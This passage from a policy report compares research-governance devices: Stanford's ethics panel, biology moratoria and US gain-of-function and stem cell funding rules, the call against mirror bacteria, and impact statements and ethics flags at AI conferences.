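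Genome Canada, which funds genetics research, requires applicants to address ethical, legal and social issues. Rothstein and colleagues found that public funders consider the wider consequences of research in half of the 22 countries they studied. Like the rules for ethics committees, such requirements don't show how often funders reject scientifically good proposals because of them. The US National Institutes of Health often considers societal implications but usually explains individual decisions only to the applicants.

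### Can a coach change which projects go ahead?

The Stanford panel refused none of the 41 projects it reviewed in its first year. This doesn't prove that it never would, since a panel that rejected one project in 14 over the long run would still have about a 5% chance of approving 41 in a row. But refusal was plainly meant to be rare. Levi said that the review raises questions and that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher". At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects.

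One good argument for coaching is that the panel depends on researchers to tell it about risks, and they have less reason to be frank if they could lose the grant for it. A refusal also wouldn't have produced the building team's new work on privacy. Bernstein and colleagues want to help researchers find workable safeguards, which seems better than turning down a project like the AI tutor.

Yet most of the researchers were willing to give the panel more power. In the survey, 20 of 26 agreed to some degree that it should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Of the 11 interviewees who supported this, five strongly preferred that the panel work with a team first.

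The objections came mostly from engineers. One feared that HAI would start adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit. Another argued that the chance that research might have troubling results could be a reason to study the subject more closely. A medical researcher asked why a panel should have authority over funding if it faces no consequences when it approves something harmful.

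Because merit review comes first, the panel sees only projects that HAI already wants to fund, and it can't compare a risky proposal with a safer one that narrowly missed the list. The panel would have more say over which research happens if HAI sent it a longer list and let it influence the final choice, but this is close to the combined score that worried the engineer.

The review may also lead researchers to drop an idea before they apply. HAI could look for this by comparing the topics of applications before and after 2020. A fall in proposals for surveillance technology, for example, would be some evidence of this, although researchers might have taken those ideas to another funder.

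The same problem would limit a stricter panel. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can still seek money elsewhere. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that a refused project might just move to a funder that doesn't ask about its consequences.

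## Moratoria and funding rules in the life sciences

Stanford's panel could hold back a grant, but it recommended all 41 projects it reviewed in its first year. Biologists and the governments that fund them have sometimes stopped a whole line of research for months or years. These cases help test whether more powerful devices have more effect.

### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 a student of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed putting DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. Other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. By 1974 researchers could use bacteria to copy DNA from almost any organism, so the worry extended beyond Berg's laboratory.

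In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in Science. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique and had a lot to lose from a pause. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg and colleagues wrote that the pause would last "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and scientists had settled some of the open questions.

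The signatories could not enforce the moratorium, and many scientists protested. Even so, it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but few groups could do the experiments, and anyone who broke the pause would probably have struggled to publish the results.

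In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists (134 by *Time*'s count) and several lawyers met at Asilomar, California, to decide how work could resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the terms in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*. Most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside them. Participants also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available.

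In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as biologists came to think that most of the work was safer than they had feared.

The guidelines are still a condition of NIH funding. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), the draft would extend coverage to naturally occurring human pathogens and toxins and keep the requirement that institutions have biosafety committees.

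The moratorium on recombinant DNA research had a lasting effect on procedures and safeguards. It paused the research only briefly, as its organisers intended. They also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the Asilomar agenda. This narrow agenda made agreement possible within a few days but left the purposes of the research largely undiscussed.

### Pauses and reviews for dangerous pathogens

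The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines "gain of function" as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The policy dispute concerns the small part of gain-of-function research that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In 2011 it emerged that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both men, announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted about a year, and journals published both studies before it ended. The flu researchers stopped only after the main experiments had succeeded, unlike the biologists who in 1974 stopped before doing the experiments that worried them most.

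In October 2014 the US government imposed its own pause, withholding funding from research it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted 10 of them. The other 11 could not go ahead with federal money, some for as long as three years, but these figures don't show how many their researchers abandoned.

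From 2017 the health department reviewed proposals case by case. In 2018 it approved flu projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, a decision that became public only through a news report the following year. By early 2023 only three projects had gone through the review.

That number is weak evidence of how strict the reviewers were, because they saw only what the funding agency referred to them. NIH staff did not refer a grant that paid for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, for example, because they judged that it fell outside the definition. The panel could recommend against funding, but the process for referring projects to it was weak.

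A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), accused the previous administration of lax oversight at home and of funding research in China and other countries where it could not reasonably expect biosafety rules to be enforced. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, although institutions had already made plans to comply.

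The replacement took more than 14 months. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, confirmed that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. The notice doesn't give the number of paused projects.

### The rules of July 2026

The new policy, issued by the United States Government (2026) on 20 July, divides the research it covers into four categories.

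| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a review body finds that it does not meet the definition |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other international research that could pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

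Research is "dangerous" if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one.

A project in the second category goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing that the project may meet the definition. With a committee of at least five life scientists at the institution, the researcher then prepares a first analysis of risks and benefits.
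2. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan. The plan must change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.
3. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

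These rules address the weak trigger for review in 2017. Every applicant for federal life-science money must declare whether their work meets the definition, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative declarations each year. A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility.

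The second step is also unusual because researchers must change the technical design before they receive any money. Stanford's panel asked for promises about design, but the national body will judge a plan that already includes modified experiments.

The policy describes the review body as independent, though the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should make refusals easier to count than they were after 2017. Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to establish the body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review body both exist.

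### What limits on stem cell funding did to American research

None of these pathogen policies came with an estimate of what researchers would have done without them. Such an estimate exists for an earlier US restriction on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo.

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. States and private donors could still fund work on new lines, but a scientist who used both kinds of money had to keep the two sets of projects in separate laboratories. Although the policy opened the first clear route to federal funding in this field, researchers experienced it as a restriction, partly because the previous administration's plans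 had led them to expect more.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how many papers each year cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which it took from an NIH report of June 2001. It classed a citing paper as American if the corresponding author worked in the United States.

American science might have lost ground to other countries even without the funding restriction, so the study compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both were celebrated breakthroughs of 1998 with American pioneers, but no funding restriction applied to RNA interference. Scientists could not easily move between the two fields.

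Suppose that before the policy, American and foreign groups each published 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. Afterwards, each publishes 200 a year on RNA interference. The foreign groups also publish 200 on stem cells, but the Americans publish only 120. The comparison suggests that the Americans would have published 200 without the policy, so the shortfall is 40%.

Furman and colleagues estimated that American output was 35 to 40% below the expected level overall. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

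Researchers at the top 25 American universities almost caught up after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell in 2001 but was unaffected after that.

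The rule itself may not have caused the whole fall. American output was already down by about 51% in 2001, although the announcement came in August and research takes months to publish. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election discouraged scientists, and they concede that it may explain some of the later decline too. The result also depends on the comparison used. When they replaced RNA interference with other stem cell research, only the fall in 2002 and 2003 stood out. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists blocked from one kind of stem cell could switch to another.

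The estimate may also overstate the American shortfall because it compares American output with foreign output. If the American restriction encouraged other countries to invest, the policy itself raised foreign output.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, cite an earlier study in which people working in regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them an opening. But when they counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, they found that American researchers had contributed to 34% of them, compared with 31% in other stem cell research and 34% in RNA interference. They concluded that US funding policy had no significant effect on the overall American contribution.

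The two studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest, because both found an early lag followed by a recovery. Vakili and colleagues covered a longer period in which most of the papers appeared after 2003, so the early lag barely affects their total. The earlier study is the better source on the disruption itself, and the later one on how much of it lasted.

The restriction had a clearer effect on where research happened. States that funded stem cell research early pulled ahead, and California alone accounted for 30% of American publications. Almost 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author, usually from a country with permissive rules. The creation of new cell lines, which the policy directly targeted, did decline in the United States. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho that put the fall at about 6% relative to other American research in the field.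 Work on creating new lines made up less than 10% of the field's publications.

Stricter national rules seem to have had a larger effect. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, where laws or cultural norms constrained the research more broadly. From 1999 to 2010, these countries produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers. Some of that gap may reflect scientists who shared their country's objections and would have avoided the work anyway. But the gap is also consistent with the idea that a law covering everyone is harder to avoid than a condition on one source of funding.

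### The call not to build mirror bacteria

The stem cell rule interrupted a field that was already growing. In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop another field before it reached that stage, asking colleagues in the Science article *Confronting risks of mirror life* not to create mirror bacteria.

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away.

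"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" called for an end to research aimed at creating mirror-image organisms, and asked funders to say they would not support it, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real. It did not object to mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make longer-lasting drugs.

Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Her decision is an effect at the highest of the four levels. Stopping also required fairly little sacrifice, because few laboratories had this goal and none had a product to protect.

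Researchers have since met to discuss the risk, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. It is harder to decide which preliminary work the limit should cover, because some of the machinery for making mirror-image drugs could also help researchers build a mirror cell.

In the United States, the request is now part of a funding rule. A footnote to the July 2026 policy classes the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. Computer modelling is still allowed unless it involves an institution or person of concern. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) called the footnote excellent and in line with what many of the scientists behind the Science article wanted. The policy doesn't mention the article, but the timing suggests that the article probably had some influence.

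### Objections to stopping research

Many microbiologists think the new American rules will block research that protects people. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's categories are so broad that shutting down the work they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's strategy chief, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported similar warnings from infectious disease and biosafety experts.

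The government replies that it hasn't banned defensive work. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, says researchers can still develop essential medical products and countermeasures against bioterrorism. Agencies can also request a faster review, within 30 days, in a declared emergency or when national security requires it.

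This reply only partly answers the objection. A company developing a vaccine may depend on earlier research into how a virus could change, and some of that research might involve outcomes on the prohibited list. A footnote calls for weighing the benefits to medicine against the harm, but the main text prohibits anything that meets the definition. Much will depend on how the review body reads the two together. Officials eventually exempted almost half of the projects stopped by the earlier pause, which suggests that the problem is real.

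People also disagree about whether the definition is clear enough. The older American rules relied largely on a list of regulated pathogens, while the new ones focus on the research's possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). ASPR calls the result "a single, clear standard". But research counts as having the potential for harm if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two experts could easily disagree about that. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria.

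Wain-Hobson supports the policy and welcomes the room it leaves for judgement, because nobody can list in advance everything biologists might do. Mirror bacteria, for example, could not have been on a list of known pathogens. But a vague rule backed by a five-year penalty may deter researchers from work the policy allows.

Because of the stem cell studies, displacement is the hardest objection to dismiss. The 2026 policy applies only to federally funded institutions and projects, and it acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. Universities with federal life-science money must report any such research they do with other funds. The policy only encourages companies without federal money to adopt similar oversight, but warns that failing to do so could affect their chances of getting federal funds later. The United States can refuse to fund research in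 China, but it can't stop the Chinese government from funding it.

Pathogen research may be harder to move than stem cell research, because the most dangerous work needs expensive high-security laboratories. Some supporters of cutting off funding also make an argument that applies even if the work moves. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that the government has a duty not to "fund research that could put [the American people] at risk". Cutting off the money achieves that aim, but it could raise the risk of a pandemic for everyone if a project moves to a less careful laboratory.

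## Impact statements at AI conferences

The American rules on pathogens and stem cells were conditions of federal funding, so a company that paid for its own research could mostly ignore them. AI conferences have some influence over companies, because company researchers also want to publish. Researchers present much of the best work in AI at a few large, peer-reviewed conferences. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed all 1,898 papers from one of the largest, the 2020 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), and found that about 39% had at least one industry affiliation.

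That year NeurIPS required every paper to include an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible social consequences.

### A proposal to change peer review

The idea came from Brent Hecht and 11 other computer scientists, who published *It's Time to Do Something* on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery in March 2018. Computer scientists usually wrote only about the benefits of their work, and Hecht and colleagues wanted peer review to make them disclose the likely harms too. According to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, the proposal aimed to let other researchers see these effects and to encourage work on reducing the harmful ones.

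NeurIPS announced its rule in early 2020. The call for papers told authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors of very theoretical papers could write that it was not applicable. Reviewers had to check whether the authors had addressed the subject adequately, but could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Yet the call also warned that the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds, so authors could easily be confused about how much the statement mattered. (Separate ethics reviewers looked at some papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged.)

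The impact statement requirement was a weaker device than a stage gate or a funding panel. Only the authors had to deliberate, and they had the most to gain from publication. They had already finished their experiments, and a poor answer had almost no consequences for them. The requirement's strength was that it applied to thousands of researchers who would never have invited an ethicist into their laboratory.

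### How a paragraph might change later research

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, explain how the rule could do some good. Several of them had also written an unofficial guide to help authors with their statements, so they wanted it to work, but they warned that success was "by no means guaranteed". Their reasoning resembles the British AREA framework for responsible innovation. For the engineers with the through-wall breathing sensor, it would go roughly like this:

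1. **Anticipation.** While writing the paper, the engineers realise that a stalker could use the sensor. They know its technical limits better than anyone, so they can also explain when it gives false readings.
2. **Action by others.** A second group reads the statement and works on a way to block the signal. Officials learn of the problem before the sensor goes on sale.
3. **Coordination.** Other papers on sensing mention the same risk, which shows that researchers broadly agree about it and helps officials justify a rule.
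4. **Reflection.** The engineers get used to thinking about consequences, and choose or design their next project differently.

Prunkl and colleagues point out that ethics boards and funders intervene much earlier than a conference does. By the time the engineers submit their paper, they have already built the sensor. They can still withhold the circuit diagrams, but a statement can affect what they build only through the fourth step, when they start something new.

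Some evidence already suggested that researchers would struggle with the first step. Prunkl and colleagues describe a trial, published by Owen and Goldberg in 2010, in which applicants for a British nanoscience grant had to list the risks of their work. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who had considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

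### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues extracted the statement from every accepted paper and measured its length. They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the other 361 to see whether the authors had opted out. They counted 185 opt-outs, or about 10% of papers, although some were hard to classify.

The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some contributors to the paper had worked mainly on this analysis. The analysis was serious, but it came after OpenAI had trained the model.

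Engagement depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Among application papers, impact statements in language papers averaged 223 words, even excluding the GPT-3 paper, while those in computer vision papers averaged 166. Computer vision researchers had at least as much to discuss, since their field includes techniques for recognising and tracking people.

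Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. They call this count a crude measure because an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in medicine, without using any of these synonyms.

Nanayakkara and colleagues coded 300 of the statements by theme, taking papers in random order and stopping when new statements added little. Efficiency was the most common impact, appearing in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Jobs and the media (mainly misinformation) each appeared in only 6%. One researcher did the coding and discussed the themes with the others, so another team might get somewhat different percentages.

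The prominence of efficiency suggests that many authors treated the statement as another place to describe technical merits. They often mentioned that an algorithm was faster without adding that it might save energy or make surveillance cheaper.

The best statements explained how a harm would come about. Mate and colleagues had built an algorithm to support community health workers, which could plan for far more cases at once than a person could. They wrote that it "could encourage the automation of applicable interventions via automated calls or texts", and that health workers might lose their jobs as a result. A reader can act on that explanation, for example by asking a clinic how it plans to use the software. Another paper's statement identified no harms: "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts."

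Many statements fell between these two. Some authors listed benefits and then added a sentence about malicious users. Others argued that their method only improved on existing technology, so it gave nobody a new way to do harm. That argument can be true of each paper separately even when a hundred such papers together make a harmful use practical.

The rule did change what researchers wrote. Nanayakkara and colleagues compare their results with a study by Birhane and colleagues, who found that influential machine-learning papers very rarely discussed benefits or harms to society. The two groups of papers aren't matched, but the difference is large, and a compulsory section on social consequences was very likely to produce some discussion of them.

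It is less clear how much thought researchers put into the statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. Most spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Respondents tended to be nonchalant about the requirement and to see it as a burden. They were unsure how reviewers would assess the statements and wanted to see examples.

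The survey also found some benefits. Some supporters of the rule valued the thinking more than the text it produced, and 16% of all respondents, only about eight people, had asked someone outside for help. A survey this small may attract people with strong opinions. But asking for help is a change in procedure, and in the nanoscience trial it was associated with better answers.

### From a statement to a checklist

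NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The 2021 organisers consulted a survey of authors, a workshop on the subject and other research communities, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They introduced a checklist, which also covered matters such as reproducibility. It included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer no, and those who discussed harms could do so anywhere in the paper.

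The new question was better in one respect, because it asked only about harms. Authors needed little encouragement to describe benefits, and Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some had confused the 2020 statement with the sections of grant applications that ask about benefits. But discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, and authors could use that page for another experiment instead.

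The change also made it harder to see how authors responded. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors no longer had to put the discussion in a labelled section, so anyone who wanted to compare these discussions would have to search each paper in full.

### The rules in 2026

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist. It does not require a section on broader impacts, but it asks authors to consider possible harms within the page limit. Under the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason for rejection, and reviewers should reward authors who are open about possible harms.

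The 2026 call for papers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) limits the main text to eight pages, but ICML lets the impact statement run to any length. ICML asks reviewers about the societal impact of the work and invites them to suggest improvements where authors haven't dealt with it adequately, according to the review form reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). In 2025 ICML also told authors who used data containing copyrighted material to address this in their impact statement.

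The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lets authors decide whether to discuss the impact of their work. For its 2027 conference, which took submissions until 16 September 2026, ICLR recommends an ethics statement of up to a page, outside the page limit, if a paper raises ethical questions. Every author must agree to follow the conference's code of ethics, which ICLR describes as a set of principles and not as prescriptive. Unlike the ethics statement, a statement on how AI tools contributed to the paper is compulsory.

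Similar requirements have spread to specialised fields, with similar results. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett et al., 2025) reviewed five years of papers from two music-technology conferences and a selection of prominent work. Some authors used their ethics statements to critically examine the wider effects of their research, but most did not.

### Does writing a statement change the next project?

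None of these studies can show whether impact statements change what researchers build. Ashurst, Nanayakkara and their colleagues analysed texts, and Abuhamad and Rheault asked researchers about a statement they had just written. None of the studies followed up with the same researchers a few years later to see what they were working on. Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was too early to know whether the rule had shifted anyone's research. They suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether concerns in one year's statements turned up in the next year's work.

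The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought most authors had written their statements near the end of the project, because the statements described its effects in retrospect. Do and colleagues later interviewed computer scientists, who still rarely considered unintended consequences. An hour or two of thought can be enough to notice a problem. Stanford's panel asks for that thought before the university pays for the research, whereas a NeurIPS author has to remember the lesson until the next project and then be willing to give something up for it.

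Researchers could now track the later work of people who submitted to NeurIPS in 2020, but the results would be hard to interpret. Those who wrote detailed impact statements may already have cared more about safety or privacy, which would also explain any later work on those subjects. Comparing NeurIPS authors with people who submitted to a conference that didn't require statements would help a little, although many AI researchers submit to several conferences.

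The conferences could run a better test themselves. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, with approval from an institutional review board, and ICML ran one in 2026 on reviewers' use of language models. Organisers could ask a random half of authors for a full statement, give the others only the checklist, and compare the two groups' papers three years later. This might miss a small effect, but it could show whether statements have a large enough effect on research agendas to justify requiring them from everyone.

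### Too late, too easy or too speculative?

Critics object that a statement comes too late to affect the research. Defenders reply that authors can start it early, and Hecht advised NeurIPS authors to do so because it leaves time to change the project. Few could start early in 2020, because the conference announced the rule when much of the work was already well advanced. Authors now know about the checklist a year ahead, so they have time to, but a checklist gives them less reason to begin early than a compulsory statement would.

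A separate section can also make ethics look like something to add at the end. UK Research and Innovation, the body that oversees Britain's research councils, removed the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. A funder can ask for this more easily than a conference can, because a funder reviews the project before the research is done.

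Another worry is that researchers will treat the statements as a formality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, supported the requirement but warned that it would be counterproductive if statements became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Some authors did copy the wording that the conference suggested for papers with no foreseeable consequences. Prunkl and colleagues think better incentives would help, such as prizes for good statements, comments from outside experts and encouragement to cite other researchers' statements. They also think guidance is hard to get right, because detailed instructions lead to boilerplate and vague ones lead to poor statements.

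Stricter enforcement could also backfire, because authors would describe fewer harms if reviewers could reject papers over them. NeurIPS avoids this by telling reviewers to reward candour, but it usually doesn't penalise authors who say nothing. It could reject papers for omitting obvious harms but never for disclosing them, provided reviewers could agree on which harms were obvious.

Company researchers may have a further reason to say little, because, as Prunkl and colleagues note, employers have an incentive to play down risks that threaten their business or expose them to lawsuits. The 2020 opt-out rates don't show this, since 7% of papers written entirely by industry authors opted out, compared with 11% of purely academic ones. But authors who write a statement can still leave out the risk that matters most to their employer.

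The hardest objection to answer comes from theorists, who say the effects of their work are hard to predict. A new proof about how quickly an algorithm reaches a solution might eventually improve medical scanners, missiles and film recommendations. Prunkl and colleagues concede that forecasting such effects is very difficult even for social scientists and ethicists who specialise in it, and computer scientists seldom have that training.

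Theory papers in 2020 were allowed to skip the statement, but 75% included some kind of statement anyway. Some of these were useful. One, for example, explained that the paper's results could help people design tools that prevent leaks of private information. For the proof about algorithms, though, "not applicable" may be the most honest answer, and requiring more would probably produce filler.

ICLR avoids this by asking for a statement only where a paper raises ethical questions, but researchers have to notice those questions first. A researcher who sees tracking moving objects as a geometry problem may see no reason to write about the people the method could be used to track.

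## Ethics flags in peer review and what authors do afterwards

Since 2020 several AI conferences have let reviewers raise an ethics flag, a formal request that the organisers examine a paper on ethical grounds. Authors who treat tracking as a geometry problem may overlook the people their method could follow, but a reviewer might think of them. Unlike an impact statement, a flag brings in people with no stake in the paper, and it can lead to rejection.

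### From a ticked box to a decision

Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe the procedure at NeurIPS. If the engineers submitted a paper on their through-wall breathing sensor, it would go roughly like this:

1. A technical reviewer notices that the engineers recorded people in neighbouring flats without asking them. The reviewer ticks a box on the review form and picks a category, such as privacy.
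2. The organisers assign two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, who may come from outside machine learning.
3. The ethics reviewers comment on the problem and suggest changes, such as deleting the recordings.
4. The engineers, who have already seen their technical reviews, can reply.
5. The area chair, a senior researcher responsible for the paper, weighs all the reviews and accepts or rejects it. In serious cases the conference's organisers join the decision. They can also accept the paper on condition that the engineers make certain changes.

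Ethics reviewers only advise. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* leave the final decision to the area chairs and reserve rejection for gross violations. Ethics reviewers also have little time. They had ten days for the main track in 2024 (NeurIPS, 2024). Like an impact statement, their review comes only after researchers have built the system.

### Many flags and few rejections

In 2020 NeurIPS sent only papers with strong technical reviews to its ethics reviewers. It sent 13 papers, according to the organisers' account quoted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021). NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. Some authors had to rewrite their impact statements, and others had to change the work itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

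The following year's organisers wanted ethics review to be "educational, not prohibitive", so they sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers, even those with little chance of acceptance. They rejected one paper because its authors couldn't realistically make the necessary changes in time.

Language technology conferences have similar procedures. At NAACL (2021), the ethics chairs recommended conditions for 15 of the 30 flagged papers still in contention, and the programme chairs imposed conditions on seven papers. Most of these authors had to clarify matters such as how they had treated human subjects, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). The table also includes figures from ICLR (2023) and ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

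| Conference | Flagged papers | Accepted conditionally | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 (strong papers only) | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 7 | 4 recommended |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | Not reported | 4 recommended |

Flags have since become more common. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report 500 flagged papers across the main and datasets tracks. They found no apparent ethical issue in 153 of these. In four, all about datasets, they considered the problems serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. NeurIPS (2024) reports 502 flagged papers in 2023 and 958 in 2024, or 5.48% of that year's submissions.

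These rates are weak evidence of how ethical the research is. NeurIPS (2023), which puts the 2022 total at 474 instead of 500, reports that the flag rate fell from 4.37% to 3.77% in 2023. Its ethics chairs interpreted this, along with a fall in flagged dataset papers, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. By that reasoning, the higher rate a year later would mean that researchers had become less careful. The rate probably depends at least as much on how reviewers understand the form as on the ethics of the research.

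Reviewers don't apply the flag consistently. In 2021, as part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

In about 35% of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews, both ethics reviewers said there was no ethical issue. Bengio and colleagues found that some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. Others had failed to flag papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers found some of these papers late in the process by searching for keywords.

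### What ethics reviewers ask for

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) analyzes all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. The sample includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but only those rejected papers whose authors agreed to publish their reviews. Ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers remained private.

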